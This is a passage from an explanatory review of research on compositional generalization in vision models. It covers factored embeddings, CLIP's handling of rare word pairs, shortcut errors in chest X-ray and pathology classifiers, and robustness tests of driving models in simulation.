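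An unfamiliar value of one factor can also cause errors in other factors whose values are familiar. When Sethi and colleagues asked a model trained on four factors for an unfamiliar position, its accuracy on familiar shapes fell from 100% to 32%. So an error in recognizing or drawing a familiar shape doesn't prove that the combination of factors caused it.

### Linearly factored features

Uselis and colleagues also examined why coverage helps. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Embeddings are *linearly factored* if each one is a sum of one vector per factor value:

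u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square)

This is the additive table again, with vectors in the cells instead of distances.

Uselis and colleagues prove that training on two combinations per value can be enough if the embeddings of all combinations, including unseen ones, are exactly factored. For two factors with n values each, a linear classifier trained on these 2n combinations will be right on the other n(n − 2). With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations is enough to classify the other 80 correctly. The proof also assumes that the vectors of the 2n values span 2n − 1 dimensions, which is impossible if the embedding has fewer dimensions than that.

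The training combinations also must not split into separate groups that share no factor values. Suppose red and blue objects are always squares or circles, while green and yellow objects are always triangles or stars. Each color then appears with two shapes, and each shape with two colors, but the classifier can still use shape to tell red from green, so it may call a red triangle green.

Networks trained from scratch acquired factored embeddings only late. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as coverage rises:

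- Below about 10% coverage, the features are mostly spurious. Even a new linear classifier, trained on all combinations, recovers the factor values less than 80% of the time, and accuracy on unseen combinations is at chance.
- Between about 25% and 75%, such a classifier recovers both factors perfectly, so the embedding contains the information. The original network still gets only 60% to 80% of unseen combinations right, because the embeddings are only partly additive.
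- Above 75%, sums of single-value vectors explain more than 80% of the variation in the embeddings, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeds 90% in most collections.

Two combinations per value are therefore enough once the features are factored, but these networks needed training data from most of the grid to develop such features. Sethi and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice in their generators. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on unseen combinations was only about 40%. With four colours it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. No carmaker could collect data for three quarters of the combinations in a table with 36,864 cells.

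If a large model has already learned to represent each factor separately during pretraining on other data, a hospital might need to supply its own data for only a few combinations.

#### Do current encoders have such features?

Uselis and colleagues tested four pretrained image encoders, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations, then used sums of these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every image collection, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but no encoder came close to perfect accuracy on all factors. In a second test, small classifiers trained on pretrained features consistently beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. These classifiers also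 kept improving as the number of training combinations grew, so pretraining reduced the need to cover many combinations in the training data but did not remove it.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* starts from the assumption that recombination works and examines what that requires of the encoder. It sets three requirements for linear classifiers on top of a fixed encoder. The embedding space must have room for every combination. Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all the others correctly. They must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on.

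The paper proves that, for yes-or-no factors and standard training, embeddings can meet these requirements only if they are linearly factored and the directions of different factors are perpendicular. For example, if the step from "no drain" to "drain" pointed partly in the direction of "pneumothorax", adding a chest drain would raise the pneumothorax score of a healthy lung.

Current encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP (a CLIP variant with a different training loss) and DINO families have part of this structure. Sums of one vector per factor value explain 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in their embeddings, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions of different factors have an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Classifiers trained on 10% of all combinations also got more of the unseen ones right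 when the encoder's embeddings were closer to such sums.

The word "requires" in the title is stronger than most applications need. A hospital has one training set, and its classifier doesn't have to agree with classifiers trained on every other permitted set. An encoder that falls short of the ideal may still handle the combinations that matter to that hospital. But the hospital can't infer this from the encoder's size, because even the large pretrained models only partly meet the conditions.

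### Two generators with the same data

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained different image generators on the same combinations and got opposite results, so coverage is not the only thing that matters. Each image shows a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training set contains one combination and the three that differ from it in a single factor, with 1,500 images of each. An additive rule would determine the other four from these. Three of those four are one change away from the nearest training combination, and the last is two changes away.

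Farid and colleagues compared DiT, a diffusion model that predicts continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, which assembles an image from a fixed vocabulary of codes:

| Model and input | Training combinations | One change away | Two changes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, exact factor values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| DiT, text descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| DiT, text with some factors left out | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
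| MaskGIT, exact factor values | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |

Experiments that swapped one component at a time showed that most of the difference came from the type of output. Models that predict continuous quantities recombined well even without diffusion. MaskGIT still failed on the combination two changes away when given more layers, larger batches or longer training. The explanation remains speculative, and continuous output doesn't guarantee success. A continuous-output model that generated the image piece by piece in a fixed order reached only 46.9% two changes away, compared with 6.2% for its discrete counterpart.

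The two middle rows matter for models trained on web data because web captions use coarse words and leave out much of the picture. DiT received complete information for only the first row. With incomplete captions, it almost never produced the combination two changes away.

Farid and colleagues also trained a continuous and a discrete version of a model that predicts driving videos, using data without left or right turns at one time of day. The continuous version reproduced the two missing combinations 161% and 207% more often than the discrete one, but the absolute accuracy of both was modest.

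### The case for scale

Most of these experiments use artificial images and small models, and there are good reasons to expect large models to do better. The simplest is that a big enough dataset may already contain the combination. In that case there is no combinatorial shift, and the result is as good for the user as if the model had recombined the factors successfully.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often test items contain a set of objects that never occurred together in training. They used CLIP models trained on datasets of various sizes, up to the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M, and two standard tests in which a model has to find the photo that matches a caption. Depending on the training data, 17% to 44% of the test items contained such a set, and this share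 generally fell as the training data grew.

The models also ranked the right photo in their top ten nearly as often for the new sets of objects as for familiar ones. Their success depended on how often each object had appeared in training, whether or not the objects had appeared together. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects, rather than new combinations, limit CLIP's performance.

This is good evidence of an undemanding kind of recombination. A set of four objects counts as new if all four never appeared together in one image, even if every pair did. Recognizing one or two of the objects may also be enough to put the right photo in the top ten. The test also covers only which objects are present, not how one changes the appearance of another, as a disease and its treatment do in an X-ray.

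Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the strongest theoretical case for scaling in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of artificial tasks, in which each task combines a few modules from a larger set, and trained plain neural networks on some of the combinations. With enough training tasks and neurons, the networks also solved combinations they had not seen. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

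Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate every mixture with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorizing all the mixtures would take exponentially many neurons. As the number of modules grows, recombining them therefore takes far fewer neurons than memorizing their mixtures, although there is no proof that training will find this solution.

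This success has the same precondition as the additive tables. Every module must appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only among themselves. Otherwise, as Redhardt and colleagues show, no network of any size can reliably learn the right rule. Performance also suffered when some modules appeared only rarely. Researchers can ensure that the modules are linked in artificial tasks, but nobody has a list of the modules behind real images.

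A model can also appear to handle new combinations when the test combinations are equivalent to ones it saw in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained language-model architectures to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Models that output only the final answer seemed to handle unseen sequences. But many of those sequences gave the same result as a training sequence. For example, sorting letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting. When they removed these equivalents from the test, accuracy fell almost to zero. The problem is worse for commercial language models because their training data are largely unknown, so a correct answer may come from recombination or from memory.

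### Rare pairs in web-scale data

Even very large datasets lack most possible combinations of factors. Uselis and colleagues matched adjectives with nouns in LAION-400M and found that most pairs did not occur, and that plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing.

More data can fill in most of the common pairs of factors long before it makes much difference to combinations of three or four. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) count 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M. These words form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. Even if every one of the 400 million captions contained ten different words from the list, the captions would hold at most 48 billion different triples, less than 3% of the total. Many triples make no sense, but others describe ordinary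 scenes, such as a snowy country road at night.

Qu and Xie then tested whether rare pairs matter for accuracy. For two words a and b, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

which is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative if they do so less often. This separates rare pairs from rare words. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an object that CLIP had to name together with a second thing. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated ones.

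A larger model barely helped. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. All four were trained on LAION-400M, so this comparison doesn't show whether a larger dataset would help.

The generated images might have been odd in other ways, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photos and found a gap of 10 points. Training CLIP on such edited photos reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photos but made little difference on the generated images, so the training had not fixed the problem in general.

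These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. CLIP can recognize familiar objects in new combinations well enough to find a photo, and still name them less reliably than in combinations it has seen. A 14-point drop would matter in a diagnosis, though it may not in an image search.

*Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* tested CLIP models on about 21,000 unusual attribute-object pairs, such as a straw bathtub, excluding any found in several large training sets. Models trained on more data generally did better, but one trained on an unfiltered collection did worse than one trained on a filtered version with seven billion fewer images.

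Adding the wrong data can even do harm. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of objects and styles, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of objects:

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photos | 19.5% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects from the list of possible answers | 19.2% |
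| Photos and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photos, four other styles and sketches of other objects from the list | 28.1% |
| Photos, four other styles and sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| Photos, four other styles and sketches that include the test objects | 44.3% |

All the models were trained on photos of the test objects. Variety in style helped considerably, but the best model trained without sketches of those objects still scored more than 7 points below the model trained with those sketches.

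The models that had seen sketches of other objects faced only a new combination, but they did slightly worse than the models that had never seen a sketch, which faced a new factor value. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models trained on sketches had learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects sketched in training. Replacing those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't possible answers removed this shortcut and raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%. A hospital could create the same shortcut by adding images from a new scanner that it has so far used for only a few of the diseases in its data.

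## What happens in medical imaging?

RadEdit, a 2023 experiment by Pérez-García and colleagues, used edited X-rays to test classifiers on combinations that were absent or rare in their training data. One set of images showed chest drains without a pneumothorax. Another showed lungs without COVID-19 but with the visual marks of a hospital group that had supplied only COVID-19 cases.

### Editing a disease out of an X-ray

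The editing tool is a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. Drains and pneumothoraces tend to appear together in those X-rays too, so the tool can learn the same shortcut as the classifiers it is supposed to test. When Pérez-García and colleagues tried to remove a pneumothorax with LANCE, an earlier method that uses only a text instruction, the drain also disappeared.

RadEdit prevents this with two masks, each marking a region of the image. The *edit mask* covers the disease, and the *keep mask* covers whatever has to stay. An edit works as follows:

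1. Add noise to the X-ray step by step until almost nothing of it is visible, and store every intermediate version.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise again, one step at a time. Inside the edit mask, steer it strongly with the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common radiologist's phrase for a normal chest X-ray.
3. Outside the edit mask, let the model remove noise without a prompt. It can then adjust the surroundings so that no seam shows.
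4. After each step, restore the stored version of the original inside the keep mask.

For the pneumothorax images, the edit mask was an outline of the trapped air and the keep mask was an outline of the drain. For the COVID-19 images, the edit mask was a set of boxes around the signs of disease and the keep mask was the rest of the picture. This preserved details such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which can reveal where an X-ray comes from. Pérez-García and colleagues then used a separate model to score each edit and discarded the poor ones, leaving 2,774 COVID-19 edits and 628 pneumothorax edits.

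They tested two classifiers for each disease, one with an obvious shortcut in its training data and one with better training:

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, with shortcut | Positives from one source (BIMCV), negatives from another (MIMIC-CXR) | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, better trained | Positives and negatives both from BIMCV | 74.4% | 76.0% |
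| Pneumothorax, with shortcut | CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, better trained | Another collection (SIIM-ACR), with outlines of pneumothoraces and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images are negative, so a score of 5.5% means that the classifier reported COVID-19 in 94.5% of them.

The better-trained classifiers serve as a control for flaws in the editing. Editing might leave traces that any classifier would mistake for disease, in which case the low scores would not be evidence of shortcuts. But the better-trained COVID-19 classifier did about as well on edited images as on real ones. The better-trained pneumothorax classifier scored 12 points lower on edited images, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to a milder form of the same shortcut. Flaws in the edits could also explain some of that drop.

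The COVID-19 classifier with the shortcut beat the better-trained one by almost 25 points on the real test images, so a hospital choosing between them on that test would have picked the wrong one. The shortcut may not explain the whole gap, because the better-trained classifier wasn't trained on any images from MIMIC-CXR, and the negative test images therefore came from a hospital that was new to it.

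The COVID-19 classifier failed on a combination that was absent from its training data, which have the diagonal form. The pneumothorax classifier failed on a combination that was only rare, since CANDID-PTX contains a few images that show a drain without a pneumothorax.

A third experiment is closer to testing a new factor value than a new combination of familiar ones. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a model to outline the lungs, using mostly images of healthy people, and then added pacemakers to its test images. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 97.4 to 85.0. For a model trained on patients with many abnormalities, the overlap fell from 95.5 to 87.3.

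#### Limits of edited images

The edited images test only for false alarms, and only in one cell of the table. A classifier that never reported any disease would score 100% on them, so a high score isn't enough to show that a classifier works. Testing whether it finds the disease requires other images.

The edited images also keep the anatomy of the original X-ray. The drain is still positioned to remove air, so an edited image resembles an X-ray of a patient whose lung has re-expanded, but not one of a patient whose drain removes fluid. Both patients belong to the same cell, but a classifier could treat their X-rays quite differently.

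Some changes can't be tested by editing images. For example, enlarging the heart would change the outline of the lungs, so the correct outlines used to test a lung-outlining model would no longer be valid. Someone also has to suspect a shortcut before they can design an edit to expose it. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that a drop in accuracy may reflect poor edits instead of a real weakness, and that the model they used to discard poor edits may be biased.

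### Drains on real X-rays

Tests on real patients show the same shortcut. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, collected 3,062 X-rays at a Munich hospital, taken with patients lying on their backs. A pneumothorax was visible in 760. The other 2,302 included 293 with a drain, far more than the 16 that Pérez-García and colleagues had.

Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Models trained only on public data, without outlines of the pneumothorax, reached at most 0.778 overall. In some subgroups, the drains left these models unable to detect a pneumothorax.

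Rueckel and colleagues then compared two prototypes of their own with a similar design. The table shows how well each detected a pneumothorax on one side of the chest:

| Prototype | All cases | Cases without a drain | Cases with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.726 | 0.601 | 0.767 |
| Final | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.892 |

The earlier prototype was not much better than guessing when the pneumothorax images showed no drain. Both models did worse as the share of healthy controls with drains increased, so the hardest task was to tell an untreated pneumothorax from a drain with no pneumothorax.

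The final prototype trained on fewer images, about 75,000 instead of 112,000, but every pneumothorax in them came with an outline of the detached lung surface. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines for the improvement. But the new training set also drew on additional hospitals, and the 3.4% of images from the test hospital itself included all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding examples of combinations that had been nearly absent.

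#### What could happen to a patient

A model that relies on drains makes two kinds of mistake. First, it may report a pneumothorax after the lung has recovered if the drain is still in place. A doctor who believed this result might leave the drain in longer than necessary or order more scans.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The model is most likely to miss a pneumothorax when the patient has no drain, and such a patient has usually not been treated yet. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* that a delayed diagnosis can cause a patient to deteriorate, especially one on a ventilator.

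The harm depends on how the hospital uses the model. In Munich, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that AI could move urgent cases to the front of the queue. A model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax would move patients who have already been treated ahead of those who have not.

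#### A commercial product

Nakamura and colleagues tested CXR-AID, a commercial program from Fujifilm that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since April 2023. They judged each side of the chest separately and checked the program's results against a CT scan taken within six hours of the X-ray. The program found 61.0% of pneumothoraces, after adjustment for patients who appeared more than once. It found 97.4% of large ones but only 44.9% of small ones.

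Drains made almost no difference to detection. Going by the published counts, the program found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). This is much better than the older research models did, and it suggests that the drain shortcut is avoidable. But with so few cases, the test could have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of the pneumothorax, which mattered a lot in this test.

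It also covers only patients who had a pneumothorax. The classifier that Pérez-García and colleagues tested failed on images with a drain but no pneumothorax, so checking for the same failure requires counting false alarms. CXR-AID raised 19 false alarms on 340 sides without a pneumothorax. Skin folds caused ten of them and external medical devices caused two. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists drains and skin folds among the common causes of false alarms in earlier studies of such programs, so images with a drain but no pneumothorax are still worth testing separately.

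Generalizing to a new hospital is a different problem from generalizing to new combinations of familiar factors, though the two are easy to confuse. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained classifiers on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, depending on how they pretrained the network and how much of it they retrained. Because every test image came from a source absent from training, these scores measure performance on a new factor value.

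### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans a little differently, which leaves a pattern in its images unrelated to the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique as another source of such differences.

Modern pathology models start from a foundation model that turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding. If the embedding contains information that identifies the hospital, a classifier can use that information as a shortcut, much as an X-ray classifier uses a chest drain.

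de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten foundation models encode the hospital. They used 2,000 patches with five types of cancer from five medical centres, which filled 20 of the 25 cells of the table. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. The *robustness index* is then

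R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. Above 1, the type of cancer matters more than the centre for which patches end up close together. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest value that de Jong and colleagues single out, 0.74. From its embeddings, a simple classifier could name the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

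They also traced the errors to their source. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so every error came from neighbours of the wrong type. For this step they used only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre played no role, about 20% of the wrong-type neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for all ten models. For Phikon-v2, the closest wrong-type neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases.

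These errors occurred even though each of the 20 filled cells had ten slides, so they did not depend on an unseen combination. They show that a patch can look more like a different cancer from its own hospital than like the same cancer from another hospital. When a hospital sends its first case of a disease, all the familiar slides from that hospital show other diseases, and the classifier may choose one of those diseases instead.

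#### PathoROB

The original index has a weakness. Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count on both sides of the fraction, and they pull it toward 1 without showing which of the two factors made them similar. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives a newer version that leaves them out:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

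SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from a different centre, and OS is the number of a different class from the same centre. The new index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 30 share both the class and the centre, 5 share only the class, and 15 share only the centre. The old index is (30 + 5)/(30 + 15), or 0.78. The new one is 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25, which shows the influence of the centre much more clearly.

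The newer index is part of PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 tissue classes. The researchers balanced the classes across centres so that an encoder cannot score well just because a hospital supplies mostly one disease.

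Tests of 20 foundation models found weaknesses in all of them. The hospital an image patch came from could be predicted from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This supports the argument that scale helps, but even the best models' embeddings still contained information about which hospital a patch came from.

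In one example, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. This is the same kind of error as in the drain example, but here the misleading cue was the hospital.

An embedding that contains information about the hospital does not always lead to such errors. A linear classifier can be unaffected by this information if the hospital direction is perpendicular to the disease direction, whereas a nearest-neighbour comparison always includes it because it uses the whole embedding. The robustness index therefore measures how available the hospital is as a shortcut. Whether a classifier uses that shortcut also depends on how closely hospital and disease are linked in its training data.

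### Strengthening the link between class and hospital

Public data often contain such a link. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is one of the largest open collections of tissue slides, with contributions from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes the site code can therefore infer the cancer type from it.

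Institutions are less closely tied to particular cancers than their codes are. One institution can have several codes, and de Jong and colleagues found TCGA sources that had supplied three to five of the five cancers they studied. A researcher who merges the codes by institution has examples of more combinations of institution and cancer, and can choose slides that weaken the link between the two.

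Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied the strength of the link deliberately. They used four datasets, each with two classes and two hospitals, such as benign and malignant skin tumours. The training sets always had the same number of slides, but the class and the hospital went together more and more closely. Carretero and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which for a table of this size is

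V = √(χ² / M), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

M is the number of slides, O the number in a cell, and E the number expected there if class and hospital were independent. Suppose there are 200 slides, with equal numbers of each class and from each hospital, so that E is 50 in every cell:

| V | Malignant, hospital A | Benign, hospital A | Malignant, hospital B | Benign, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
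| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Between 0 and 1, some combinations become rare. At 1, two of them are missing, and the data have the same diagonal form as the COVID-19 X-rays.

In the test slides, class and hospital were always independent, so a classifier that looked only at the hospital would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of exactly 50%. Any loss of accuracy as V rises is due to the training data, because the test slides don't change.

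Carretero and colleagues tested six foundation models without retraining them. For each one, they trained a small network to combine the embeddings of a slide's patches into a single diagnosis, and repeated this at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, across models and datasets. Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. These are the scores with the simpler of two methods for combining patches:

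| Foundation model | Skin tumours (AI4SKIN) | Breast cancer spread (CAMELYON16) | Breast cancer type (TCGA) | Lung cancer type (TCGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| KAIKO | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

CONCH and KEEP learned from images together with text, while the other four models learned from images alone. On the two TCGA tasks, CONCH and KEEP scored about 14 to 27 points higher than the others, and on breast cancer types they held up well even when the link was strong. BIFOLD reports that models trained with text were also among the most robust in PathoROB. This may be because text about a slide describes the tissue and seldom the stain. Virchow2, the only model whose original robustness index exceeded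 1, did not have this advantage here.

A low summary score can mean that a model relies on the hospital or that the task is hard even with balanced data, which may be why KEEP does so badly on CAMELYON16. The score also gives little weight to missing combinations, because V = 1, the last of five equally spaced levels, contributes only an eighth of it. A model with 90% accuracy at the first four levels and 50% at the last would still score 85, the same as CONCH's average over the four datasets.

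#### Correcting the embeddings

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the embeddings and then reverses the effect. It lowered the summary score in 34 of 48 cases and raised it in 14. The score fell by only 0.63 points on average, but individual results ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on CAMELYON16 to a loss of 8.5 for KEEP on breast cancer types.

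A linked dataset makes this kind of correction difficult. If nearly all the malignant slides come from hospital A, the average difference between the hospitals is largely the difference between malignant and benign tissue. ComBat is supposed to preserve biological differences, but it has to estimate them from the same slides. When V is 1, the two effects can't be separated using the data alone.

BIFOLD is more optimistic about corrections that leave the foundation model unchanged, and reports that several of them substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. Differences in methods and data may explain why the two findings differ. Another option is to fine-tune the foundation model itself, which raised the PathoROB scores of all seven models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

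Carretero and colleagues' experiment covers only two hospitals and two classes per task, and the TCGA breast cancer data include just 39 slides of the rarer type. But both hospitals appear in the training data at every level of V, so a new hospital cannot explain the losses. Few other medical studies separate the two problems as cleanly.

### Evidence that recombination can work

Other medical experiments have had more success with unseen combinations, though their factors are much broader. In *On the Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled 106 medical datasets by three factors: the modality (the type of imaging, such as CT or X-ray), the part of the body, and the task, such as detecting cancer or grading a disease. They merged datasets with the same three labels into 53 subsets and called the collection Med-MAT. With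 11 modalities, 14 body areas and 13 tasks, there are 2,002 possible combinations. Med-MAT covers less than 3% of them, though many of the missing combinations make no medical sense.

Cai and colleagues turned the images into multiple-choice questions and trained LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, on them. They chose LLaVA because it had been trained on very little medical data, which reduces the risk that it had already learned the answers. In each experiment, they held out one target subset and trained on two related subsets that together contained its parts. For example, to test the model on X-rays of the brain, they trained it on CT scans of the brain and X-rays of bones.

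A control model trained on the same amount of data from subsets that shared no label with the target. These are some of the results:

| Target | Training data | Control | Trained on related data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the brain | CT of the brain, X-ray of bones | 49% | 91% |
| CT of the lung | X-ray of the lung, CT of the brain | 50% | 81% |
| Skin cancer | Other skin diseases, mouth cancer | 33% | 63% |
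| COVID-19 on CT | Cancer on CT, COVID-19 on X-ray | 46% | 72% |
| Cancer on CT | Other conditions on CT, cancer on X-ray | 28% | 28% |
| X-ray of the lung | CT of the lung, X-ray of bones | 32% | 28% |

The large gains are not typical. Of the 43 pairings that Cai and colleagues list in their main experiment, 37 beat the control, and 17 did so by at least ten points. The median gain was six points. Many of the weak results came from tasks that involve grading a disease or choosing among many diseases. Cai and colleagues suspect that such tasks need more training data, because the grades look alike and there are many diseases to tell apart.

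They also took the modality, the body part and the task from three different datasets. The model was not trained on any CT scans of the brain, but its accuracy at judging their general state rose from 33% to 64% with one set of sources and to 70% with another. Its accuracy at recognizing brain cancer on CT fell slightly, from 28% to 26% with the first set and 25% with the second.

An improvement over the control does not by itself prove recombination. The control was trained on data without the target's modality, body part or task, so a model could beat it by learning just one of the three. Similarly, someone who has studied brain CT scans may be able to read a brain X-ray without ever having seen a bone X-ray.

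A larger experiment addresses this objection. For two targets, Cai and colleagues trained on all the related subsets, then removed those that shared the target's modality, body part or task, keeping the total at 15,000 images. Accuracy fell considerably with each removal, so the model was using all three kinds of information. But accuracy stayed above the starting level, so something other than recombination also helped.

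Related data helped even where direct recombination had failed. In four such cases, Cai and colleagues added up to 2,000 images of the target, and the model reached its best accuracy sooner when it also trained on related subsets. This may be the most practical result for a hospital with few images of a rare combination. But the factors in Med-MAT are coarse. It has no label for chest drains, so a model that can transfer what it has learned about brains from CT to X-ray may still mistake a chest drain for a pneumothorax.

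#### CrossMed and its anomaly

*CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025) used the same three labels on a smaller scale, with 20,200 questions and two language models that accept images. Accuracy was 83.2% when the training data shared two labels with the target, 48.7% when they shared at most one, and 58.1% when they shared none. The last figure weakens the strong support that the first two seem to give recombination. If familiar parts were what helped, removing the last of them should not have raised accuracy by more than nine points.

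CrossMed's design may explain the anomaly. The benchmark has only five combinations: chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, each with a classification task and an outlining task, and lung CT scans with classification only. Each modality occurs with a single body part, so the benchmark can't test whether a model can recombine modality and body part. For chest X-rays, training data that share two labels with the target are chest X-rays with a different task, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the images. Lung CT classification shares at most one label with any other combination, yet Singh and colleagues report 72.0% for training data that supposedly share two.

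The models' accuracy also fell from 83.2% when the wrong answer options were random to 41.0% when they were drawn from the same modality, body part and task.

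## What happens in driving and robotics?

In a driving simulator, researchers can change the weather, the road or the time of day separately, which is rarely possible with hospital data. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measures how much worse a driving model gets in simulation when one, two or three conditions differ from those in its training data.

### One, two and three changes at once

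Mallak and Maalouf describe each drive by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). These allow 96 combinations. A model receives the camera image and outputs steering and throttle. The tests are *closed-loop*, meaning each image depends on where the model has just steered the car, so small errors can build up.

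A test drive lasts 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. It counts as a success if the car gets to the end without a failure such as a collision or leaving the lane. Most of the models trained in a single condition: a dry summer day on rural roads with cars. The table shows how far success fell, relative to the training condition, when the test conditions changed:

| Change between training and test | Average drop |
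|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

In a city at night, performance falls by 28.6%, less than with either change alone. If the effects added up, it would fall by about 62%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that some changes partly cancel out, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again, while others, such as season and darkness, make each other's effects worse.

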